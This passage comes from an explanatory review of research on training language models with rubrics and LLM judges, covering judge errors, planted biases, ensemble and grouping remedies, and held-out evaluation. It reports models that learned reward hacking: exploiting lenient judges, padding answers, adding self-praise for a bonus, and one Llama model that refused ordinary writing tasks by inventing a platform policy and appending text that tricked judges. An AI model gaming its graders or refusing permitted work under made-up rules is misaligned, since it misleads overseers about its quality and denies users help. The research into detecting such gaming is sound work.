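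GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, but the starting value was still 39% because the starting model met only about a quarter of its rubrics, according to the panel. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10% of all criteria, which was already around a third of the credits it gave. A judge that usually agrees with the panel can therefore supply a poor reward when most criteria are still unmet.

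The rate is a share, so it could rise just because real gains become rarer during training. The researchers also counted the incorrect credits, and that number rose during training too. They repeated the weak-judge medical run with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The larger models earned higher panel rewards, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so exploiting the judge is not limited to small models. The main weakness of the evidence is that the researchers trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the curves vary by chance.

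### HealthBench during the medical runs

The researchers also scored the medical models every 50 steps on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. This changes the rubrics as well as the judge, since physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria.

| Training step | Trained under GPT-4o-mini | Trained under GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
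| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The model trained under the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then declined, while its training reward was still rising. The paper says the model lost 25% of its gain, but the scores it lists give about 19%. The decline is only 1.5 points out of 100, and the final model is still well above the starting model. The model trained under the strong judge ended 3.9 points higher, and most of that gap is improvement that the weak judge's model never made.

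OpenAI made GPT-4.1 and both training judges, so GPT-4.1 is not a fully independent check. A bias shared by OpenAI's models could raise both trained models' HealthBench scores. It is less likely to explain the decline after step 200, because a shared bias would normally inflate an exploited score.

### Where the judges went wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 incorrect credits. For each one, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the criterion and the judges' explanations and asked it to explain in one sentence, without mentioning the subject matter, why the training judge had wrongly given credit. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into categories.

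In 36% of the cases, the judge gave credit for a criterion that the answer only partly met. For example, it might accept an answer that mentions only blood when the criterion requires warnings about both blood and dehydration. In another 35%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer contained it. It might infer that an answer advises against antibiotics because the answer recommends only fluids. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. An answer with a paragraph on dehydration might get credit for a criterion about dehydration in pregnancy.

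GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and at every stage of training. The researchers take this as a sign that the errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than from one model's weaknesses. That may be right, but both training judges are OpenAI models, and a third OpenAI model described the errors. Repeating the breakdown with a judge from another developer would be a better test.

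These counts cover only judge error, and the stronger training judge did not fix rubric omission.

### A check that needs no judge

Re-grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the trained model itself. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, tracks how close the model's ordinary answers have come to the answers it writes when it can see the rubric.

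For each of 300 test prompts, they put the rubric in the model's instructions and drew ten answers. They then calculated how probable each answer was, according to the same model, with the rubric in view and without it. The gap is the average difference between the two log-probabilities per token (a token is a word or part of one):

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\right)$$

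$\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the log-probability of an answer given the prompt and the rubric, and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is its log-probability given only the prompt. The gap, $\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}$, is normally negative because the model wrote these answers with the rubric and assigns them a lower probability without it. For example, if $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is −0.40 and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is −0.90, the gap is −0.50. If training later raises $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ to −0.65, the gap shrinks to −0.25, and the model has become more likely to write such answers without the rubric.

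In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 during training. Under the weak judge, it began to close but then stalled or reopened, while under the strong judge it kept closing. In every run, the gap was at its best within 100 steps of the peak in panel reward. The training judge's reward always peaked at or next to the final checkpoint, so it gave no sign that training should stop. The practical benefit of using the gap was modest, though. In the weak-judge medical runs at three model sizes, choosing the checkpoint by the training judge's reward gave a panel reward 0.45% to 1.81% below the best, and choosing it by the gap gave one at most 0.13% below.

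In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's rewards for answers written with the rubric in view stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, so a decline in those answers does not explain why the gap closed. Longer answers do not explain it either, because answers lengthened most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing. The medical starting model scored 0.75 when it could see the criteria, about twice the 0.38 that the weak-judge run reached without them. The model could already supply most of what the rubrics asked for, and training only taught it to guess some of it without seeing them.

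Measuring the gap requires the rubric but no judge. A model that absorbs a faulty rubric closes the gap as well as one that absorbs a good rubric, so the method cannot detect what the rubric omits. The researchers also validated the method against the panel's rewards, so any errors the panel makes carry over into that validation.

### How much the choice of training judge matters

Mahmoud and colleagues compared two training judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) compared five, using the medical and science rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not trained as an assistant, for 100 steps under each judge. Each judge read the whole rubric and returned one overall rating, as in the best runs by Gunjal and colleagues.

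On the 3,931 English prompts in HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the test judge, the starting model scored 25.7. The trained models used the same rubrics, starting model and method, but different training judges. Their scores ranged from 29.6 with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the training judge to 33.9 with GPT-4o-mini. This 4.3-point difference is about half of the largest gain from training.

GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the test judge, so the researchers re-graded the saved answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family. The re-grading included answers from models trained with a sixth judge, GPT-4o, and with two ensembles, each a pair of judges that supplied the reward together.

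| Training judge | Scored by GPT-4o-mini | Scored by GLM-5.3-Flash | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini together | 36.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 together | 34.7 | 32.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.0 | 29.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 | 1.2 |

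Among the models trained with a single judge, the two trained under GPT judges had the largest drops in score when the test judge changed from GPT-4o-mini to GLM-5.3-Flash. With GPT-4o-mini as the test judge, the model trained under GPT-4o was 3.9 points ahead of the one trained under Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. With GLM-5.3-Flash, they tied. The models trained under GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 tied when GPT-4o-mini was the test judge, but the DeepSeek-V3.1 one was 2.4 points ahead when GLM-5.3-Flash was. A bias shared within the GPT family would produce this pattern. The researchers stress that the rankings remained similar overall, and the pair of training judges that includes GPT-4o-mini came first both times.

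The table has no GLM-5.3-Flash score for the starting model, so we can't tell how much of each gain was lost. If that judge is stricter, part of every drop comes from its strictness and not from a lost gain. The pair without a GPT judge also fell by 2.5 points, so GPT training judges can't fully explain the drops.

The spread between judges is also uncertain. The HealthBench figures appear to come from one training run per judge, and the published intervals, about one point either way, account only for the choice of test prompts. In a side experiment on 1,000 prompts, the score was 31.4 when the researchers discarded none of the training answers, 27.3 when they discarded 2% and 33.0 when they discarded 5%. There is no obvious reason why removing 2% would hurt and removing 5% would help, so training runs probably differ by several points by chance.

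Whether training appeared to help also depended on the length limit in the test. GPT-OSS-120B had rewarded long answers, and the model trained under it scored 32.2 when its test answers could be up to 8,192 tokens long. In the 1,000-prompt version of the test, the limit was 1,024 tokens. There, 97% of the model's answers reached the limit, and it scored 20.8, below the starting model's 26.6.

All five single-judge models and both ensembles scored lower than the starting model on 132 HealthBench prompts about genuine emergencies, even though their overall scores had risen. The starting model scored 0.381, and the trained models scored 0.011 to 0.063 lower. Because the drop appeared with every training judge, it probably comes from something the runs had in common, such as the rubrics or the training method, and replacing the training judge would not remove it.

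### Combining two training judges

Liu, Harrington and colleagues propose a remedy called RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles), which uses disagreement between judges during training. Averaging the ratings of two judges did not help, because the resulting model scored between the two models trained under one judge each. RaRE adds two steps.

The first step takes account of how sure each judge is. A judge picks a rating from 1 to 5, and the researchers read the probability that it gave to each possible rating. From these they calculate an expected rating $E$ and a variance, and they weight the judge by

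$$c = \frac{1}{1+\text{variance}}$$

Suppose one judge assigns 70% probability to a rating of 4 and 30% to a rating of 5. Its expected rating is 4.3, its variance 0.21 and its weight 0.83. Another judge splits evenly between 3 and 5, so its expected rating is 4.0, its variance 1 and its weight 0.5. The combined rating is 4.19, slightly closer to the more confident judge's 4.3 than the plain average of 4.15 is.

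The second step removes answers on which the judges disagree strongly. In medicine, the limit was a difference of 1.2 points on the five-point scale. An answer over the limit receives the average reward of the remaining answers in its group, so it doesn't push the model in either direction. Using both steps with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges gave a score of 36.4, compared with 33.9 for the best single judge. The confidence weights alone gave 33.0, worse than either judge on its own.

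One discarded answer argued that doctors could be justified in overriding a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, although the rubric required a clear statement that they should not. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, and a DeepSeek judge rated it 1.96. The filter removed about a quarter of the 25,600 training answers from four runs with these two judges, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of those removed. The filter therefore mostly deletes answers that GPT-4o-mini graded leniently, which may be why the RaRE model lost so little when GLM-5.3-Flash re-graded its answers.

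The researchers acknowledge that if one judge correctly flags a dangerous mistake and the other misses it, the filter discards the answer and the model gets no penalty. The gain is also less clear on GPQA-Diamond, where answers are graded against an answer key. RaRE scored 41.2% there, and training with the best single judge scored 40.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant over five training runs each.

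### A small check on a small gain

Few training papers re-grade their main results with a second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a project on training AI co-scientists as a warning that gains graded by the model itself may not carry over to stronger judges. Rao and Callison-Burch checked their instruction-following model with a second judge. On 81 validation prompts, the training judge, Gemini-3-Flash, scored the starting model at 0.756 and the trained model at 0.795, a gain of 0.039. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the gain was 0.023 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24).

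This check can't show that the training judge inflated the gain by 70%, because the researchers generated new answers for it, so both the answers and the judge changed. They had also chosen the trained model as the best of ten checkpoints on the same 81 prompts, which tends to pick a checkpoint that was lucky on the first set of answers. The gain would probably have shrunk somewhat on new answers even with the same judge. Rao and Callison-Burch call the result directionally consistent but inconclusive, and say it does not isolate the effect of the judge. Grading the old answers with the new judge and the new answers with the old judge would have separated the two effects with little extra work.

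Another experiment in their paper compares two judges on systems that had not trained against either of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash marked the reports of three commercial research systems on the same 931 criteria and agreed on 78.5% of verdicts. Gemini-3-Flash gave OpenAI's system 0.77, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 0.62. Both ranked Google's system first, but its lead over OpenAI's was statistically significant under only one of them. A gap of 0.15 between two judges can therefore arise without exploitation.

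### Planting a bias in the judge

None of these studies can prove which judge was right. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by putting a known fault into the reward. Their system, CHERRL, uses two judges, both Qwen3.5-27B. One scores each answer against the rubric in the normal way. The other only checks for a particular feature, such as praise for the answer within the answer itself. The reward is

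$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Suppose an answer earns 0.6 on the rubric, and a worse one earns 0.4 but ends by calling itself excellent. The second answer receives 0.9 and wins. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see exactly how much of a rising reward is the planted bonus.

The researchers planted four biases, one at a time, in favour of certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout. For each bias, they trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following prompts and, separately, on HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias, and its rubric score levelled off or fell while its total reward kept rising. The model did not learn to exploit the bias for blessings in the instruction-following run or the bias for a fixed layout on HealthBench. The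 researchers suspect that it produced these features too rarely to discover that they earned a bonus.

Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues traced the difference to how often successful and unsuccessful answers contained the feature in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. In both sets of prompts, exploitation began earliest for the feature that was most common among successful answers relative to unsuccessful ones. In the instruction-following runs, exploitation of preferred words began first, at step 116, and self-praise last, at step 478. There are only six data points, but it is plausible that a habit that already accompanies good answers gets reinforced along with them. If so, the biases a model exploits first may be the ones that look most like quality, which reviewers would have the most trouble noticing.

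The damage also showed up on outside benchmarks. The HealthBench score was 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. After training with a planted bias, it was 44.4 for the preferred words, 43.2 for blessings and 36.1 for self-praise. On an instruction-following test, all three models that exploited a bias scored below the starting model. But Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, showed little of this damage. The instruction-following model that learned to praise itself scored 10.5 there, against 10.3 for the starting model and 8.5 for the model trained without a planted bias. The researchers suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may reward some of the same habits.

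CHERRL shows that this kind of exploitation happens and that a score without the planted bias can reveal it, but it is weaker evidence of how much happens in ordinary training. The planted bonus is large, since the researchers count any answer that scores above 0.5 on the rubric as a success, and real judges have several smaller biases at once. The score without the planted bias also comes from a language model with biases of its own, so the planted bias is the only one the researchers know for certain.

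### A trick that worked on the outside judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated one model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the gold standard by definition. It scored about 164,000 example answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained other models on the small judges' rewards and had GPT-OSS-120B score those models' answers. Because GPT-OSS-120B's scores count as correct, a model whose scores rose under its small judge but fell under GPT-OSS-120B would be exploiting the small judge.

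They compared judges that give a score immediately with reasoning judges that write out their thinking first. On ordinary answers, the best judges of each kind were about equally good at reproducing the gold-standard scores, but the two kinds performed very differently when used to train models. Every model trained under an immediate-scoring judge eventually exploited it, with its reward approaching the maximum of 9 as its gold-standard score fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this. Giving the immediate-scoring judge a rubric for each prompt, written by GPT-OSS-120B, made it slightly more accurate but did not prevent the exploitation.

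The gold-standard scores of models trained under reasoning judges rose slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read the answers of one of these models, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. When a user asked for a 350-word essay about good habits, it refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a line that appeared to end the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. All 100 answers the researchers inspected used this strategy. GPT-OSS-120B still gave these answers high scores after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn against the trick.

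The trick also worked on another judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed an 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. Arena-Hard also used different prompts and compared answers in pairs. On the benchmark's harder prompts, the same model scored only 39%. A second model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, used a similar strategy and scored about 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts. It added requirements to the user's request that its answer already met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

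These models trained for general helpfulness on a single score, not on the weighted sum of a rubric, and a rubric that asks for specific facts should be harder to satisfy with a refusal. Still, the experiment shows that a gain can persist under a different judge and be worthless. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong training judge was the same GPT-OSS-120B, but their runs ended before step 500, and the trick in this study appeared after that. Steps are not directly comparable between the two set-ups, but the flat exploitation rate under GPT-OSS-120B may not hold for longer training.

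### Why judges from different families can share errors

The Llama model's trick may have worked on GPT-OSS-120B because the researchers had taught its Qwen training judge to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores. When they trained judges to match only the scores, models trained under those judges exploited them in ways that GPT-OSS-120B did not reward. An Alibaba model used as a judge can therefore inherit weaknesses from an OpenAI model. Developers often train models on the output of other companies' models, so choosing a judge from a different company does not guarantee different errors. This study is not evidence that unrelated families share errors, though, because GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI.

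Judges with no common ancestry can also make the same errors, because they read the same criterion. If the rubric says "discusses warning signs", every judge may read it leniently and pass an answer that has only a vague sentence about them. Language model judges from different developers also share known habits, such as favouring longer answers. If three judges agree because of such a habit, the panel counts the credit as correct.

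Mahmoud and colleagues tested their panel against human experts on 100 medical and 100 science prompts, with about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels per field. The three panel judges had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 against the experts. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so the panel was no closer to the experts. GPT-4o-mini, the weak training judge, scored 76.3 and 74.5, only four to six points below GPT-OSS-120B, although it made about seven times as many errors that training could exploit.

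In a separate check, the panel's members agreed with each other on 95% to 97% of criteria. These figures are not directly comparable with the macro-F1 scores, because the scales, answers and rubrics were different. But it is unclear whether the members agree so often because they are accurate or because they share the same habits. Disagreement among the experts could also hold down the macro-F1 scores. The researchers say they cannot rule out errors that the panel shares with the training judges.

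Adding judges does not automatically make grading more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on chatbot conversations with reference labels. Gemini-3-Flash alone matched 60.4% of the labels, while a majority vote between Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama-3.1-8B matched 57.1%, because the Llama model was right less than a fifth of the time. A panel needs judges that are individually accurate and make different mistakes, and researchers can check each judge's accuracy much more easily than whether the judges' mistakes differ.

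A new judge is therefore better at exposing an inflated gain than at confirming a real one, because a gain that survives may come from something both judges overrate. To find such cases, experts would have to mark a sample of the criteria that every judge credited, not only the disputed ones. They would need to mark the trained model's own answers, where several judges are most likely to make the same mistake. In Mahmoud and colleagues' check, experts marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which had been trained against any of these judges.

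## Scoring against criteria written by other people

If researchers change only the judge, a model that has learned to satisfy a flawed list of criteria can still score well with any judge that applies the list correctly. Researchers can also change the criteria, and how much they learn from this depends on how much the new criteria differ from the training criteria.

| Test criteria | What still matches the training criteria | What the test can detect |
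|---|---|---|
| New prompts, same rubric generator | Author, style and purpose | Memorised prompts |
| New prompts, another author, a similar kind of checklist | Style and purpose | Habits that suit one author |
| New prompts, another author, a different style and purpose | Little beyond the use of written criteria | Habits that any long checklist rewards |

A second author who writes 20-line checklists would probably also reward the two habits in the earlier example, ending with a list of warning signs and asking the user's age, because most such checklists include both. But an author who only checks whether a frightened parent could find the urgent advice quickly would reward neither.

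Testing a model on other questions from the same benchmark is the least independent check, but it can still reveal gains that don't carry over to new questions. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write 9,000 answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions with the rubrics in view, then trained a small Qwen3 model to imitate those answers. The model's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%. Its score on 2,000 other HealthBench questions fluctuated without lasting improvement.

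### How model-written criteria differ from human ones

Most training rubrics come from language models, so a human is the obvious choice of held-out author. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference a human author makes. The researchers took 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences, covering chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. They kept only difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was much longer or better formatted. Annotators who had not seen the answers then wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. Seven language models picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human rubric.

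| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven models picked the better answer more accurately with human criteria than with their own, by 22 to 28 points. Some judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had chosen pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs. Generating more criteria did not close the gap. With only two human criteria per prompt, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4%, compared with 58.0% using a full rubric of its own.

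Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with the human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. Unmatched criteria aren't necessarily wrong, because the annotators listed only essentials and some of the generated lists were about three times as long. Individual cases are more informative. In one, a user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human criteria rewarded noticing the omission and asking for the rate. The generated criteria were about the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%.

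Language models also have trouble recognising bad criteria. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and asked two models which version was better. On HealthBench rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better version 40% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 15% of the time, both below chance. If one generator writes both the training and test rubrics, the same bad criterion can therefore enter both, and the test will reward the model for having learned it.

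### Higher coverage and lower appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a model's scores on two sets of criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical prompts from RubricHub, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used. The reward was the usual weighted sum, and the training judge was Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model. Coverage is the trained model's score on HealthBench's example-specific criteria. Appropriateness is its score on the consensus criteria, which cover whether the answer makes the right decision for the user.

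Language models generated the RubricHub criteria used as the training reward, while physicians wrote both HealthBench sets. The coverage set therefore tests the model on a checklist by different authors, and the appropriateness set also has a different purpose from the training criteria.

After training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers repeated the training three times, and appropriateness ended between 24.3 and 28.4. With the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, it fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers retrained the smaller model and saved checkpoints, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 steps, and it ended at 23.8.

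One test prompt was only "My baby has a fever," and the trained model replied with 10,890 characters. The judge marked both consensus criteria that apply to the prompt as not met. One rewards a referral that is urgent enough without being alarmist or wordy, and the other rewards asking for the missing details or giving conditional advice that covers the likely cases.

The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both measures, and no clinician marked the trained model's answers. When the researchers checked DeepSeek-V4-Pro against HealthBench's physician judgments, its macro-F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst at judging how complex an answer should be, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.57 for physicians. Because this is a weakness in a study of overlong answers, the researchers also scored appropriateness with two more judges.

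| Judge | Starting model | Trained model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 19.3 |
| Doubao-lite (training judge's family) | 78.0 | 69.8 | 8.2 |

Scores fell under all three judges, but the size of the fall and the starting model's score varied widely between them. The fall was smallest under Doubao-lite, which also showed a 17.7-point gain in coverage for the trained model, compared with 5.5 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A group that tested with a judge from the training family would have reported a large gain and a modest loss.

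The starting model was not a good medical assistant either. Its short, cautious answers met many consensus criteria but missed most of the specific advice. Training replaced this weakness with another, and two checks suggest that it made the model worse overall. When judges compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the starting model's answer in 66% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did in 94%. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with fixed answers, the score fell from 65.2 to 62.6.

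### How easy criteria buy back a missed decision

The researchers checked whether the weighted sum favours easy criteria by editing the starting model's answers to 300 clinical cases, without any training, and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without explaining it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, a smaller change than the 1.1 points a harmless paraphrase added. An answer that drops the key advice and names one more item would therefore score about six points higher. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion ruled it out.

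They then retrained the model with one change at a time. Each result in the table is an average over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria worth three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
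| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Weighted sum, one appropriateness criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, one appropriateness criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Length alone does not explain the fall. Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed appropriateness, and ProRubric's answers scored almost ten points higher than these shortened answers despite being longer. The control is incomplete, however, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the starting model's.

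A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. A strong penalty restored most of the appropriateness lost in training, but largely by preventing the model from changing. With a penalty a quarter as strong, appropriateness was still low at 27.9, and coverage was only 27.7, so the model had also lost most of the benefit of training.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model without reinforcement learning, training it to imitate RubricHub's example answers, each of which was the highest-scoring of six on its rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the starting model. Coverage was 35.1 on a slightly different set of questions, about the same as the best reinforcement learning runs. So selecting answers by their rubric scores does not by itself cause the damage, though the example answers may have taught the model good habits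 unrelated to rubrics. The model's MedQA score fell from 65.2 to 59.5 after this training.

### Grouping the criteria

ProRubric, the researchers' remedy, sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or explaining the next tests. A group earns points only if the answer satisfies everything in it:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

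$I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a penalty, and 0 otherwise. The product is therefore 1 only if every $q_i$ in the group is 1. $\tilde{w}_k$ is the sum of the absolute weights in the group.

In the earlier vomiting example, answer B gave only the urgent warning, and answer C gave two pieces of easier advice but no warning. Both earned 0.50. Suppose the warning (8 points) and the absence of antibiotics (6) form one group, and the sips of fluid (5) and the question about age (3) form another. B now earns 14/22, or 0.64, and C earns 8/22, or 0.36. A drawback of grouping is that answer A, which gave the warning and recommended fluids, also earns 0.64 and gets no credit for the extra advice.

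Grouping the original wording in this way raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. The full ProRubric method also has a language model rewrite each group as a short description that ends with a condition for failure, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8, which recovers 38% of the loss but is still 17 points below the starting model. The other two judges also scored ProRubric above the weighted sum, each by about six points. When those judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's to the starting model's in 67% of decided pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the starting model's in 80%.

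The remedy is itself somewhat circular, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the grouped descriptions and then scored the models trained on them. This probably matters little, because appropriateness was 38.1 when the researchers had Doubao-lite write the descriptions, compared with 39.8 in the matching run. They attribute the remaining loss to the group scores still being added together, which lets a model make up for a failed group by completing others and earn reward for extra material.

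The results support the claim that the sum does harm, but they do not show that it is the only cause. Adding a single criterion to the ordinary sum, for answering the question and staying within its scope, raised appropriateness to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics leave out important failures. The researchers do not count the criterion as part of their method because it closely resembles what the consensus criteria check. Combining the criterion with ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, so each change fixes something that the other does not.

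### Studies that found gains

Three other studies tested their models on criteria that differ from the training rubrics, and all three reported improvements.

For their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues collected 7,034 real medical questions with pairs of model answers. Three physicians chose the better answer in each pair, and GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric from their majority choice. Physicians then corrected each draft until two agreed. The work involved 111 physicians and cost about $15,000. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They tested it on HealthBench, including its 1,000 hardest prompts (HealthBench-Hard), and on LLMEval-Med, a medical benchmark with its own expert checklists.

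| Training rubrics | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med reasoning | LLMEval-Med safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Generated from general principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

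A 30-billion-parameter model trained in the last way rose from 15.0 to 33.4 on HealthBench-Hard. These are large gains on criteria whose authors had no part in writing the training rubrics. Most of the improvement came without the physicians' corrections. The uncorrected drafts gave 16.0 of the 17.7 points gained on HealthBench-Hard, though only 6.3 of the 10.4 gained on the whole benchmark. This doesn't contradict RubricBench, because GPT-5.1 was given two answers and the physicians' preference between them when it drafted these rubrics, while the models in RubricBench were given only the prompt.

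The rubrics in the last two rows come from 119 general principles that the researchers and physicians distilled from the corrected rubrics and organised by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. Three of HealthBench's seven themes are emergency referrals, responding under uncertainty and communication suited to the user's expertise. Different people wrote the principles and HealthBench's criteria, but their ideas of what to check overlap a great deal. With the same training questions, models trained on the principle-based rubrics scored 1.5 points higher on HealthBench-Hard than models trained on the physician-corrected rubrics, and 3.9 points lower on LLMEval-Med reasoning. Both differences are small, but this overlap would produce such a pattern.

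The test is less independent in *Health-SCORE* (Yang and colleagues), which takes its 29 training criteria from HealthBench itself. On the physicians' criteria for HealthBench's health data tasks, such as writing clinical notes, Qwen3-8B scored 0.278 after training on a generic instruction to be helpful, 0.321 after training on rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt, and 0.345 after training on the 29 criteria. The test set is small because training and testing both used a theme with only 477 conversations. Training on the 29 criteria also gave the best results at both model sizes on CSEDB, a more independent test.

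In a separate experiment, the same group measured how much GPT-5's HealthBench scores rose when the relevant criteria were added to its prompt, with no training. Its context awareness score rose from 0.225 to 0.497, while its accuracy score rose only from 0.644 to 0.686. The gains were nearly the same when o3 judged the answers instead of GPT-4.1. The trained Qwen models also had the criteria in their prompts during training. If they had them during testing too, some of their advantage came from the prompt.

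*Rubrics on Trial* covers tasks outside medicine. It builds a rubric one criterion at a time and tests how each proposed criterion affects answers. A language model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it to break the criterion. The model also writes the best answer it can without meeting the criterion, then edits that one to meet it. The criterion stays only if a judge prefers, in both pairs, the version that meets it. This removes criteria such as "check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps" for a simple question about prime numbers, where a one-step answer is just as good.

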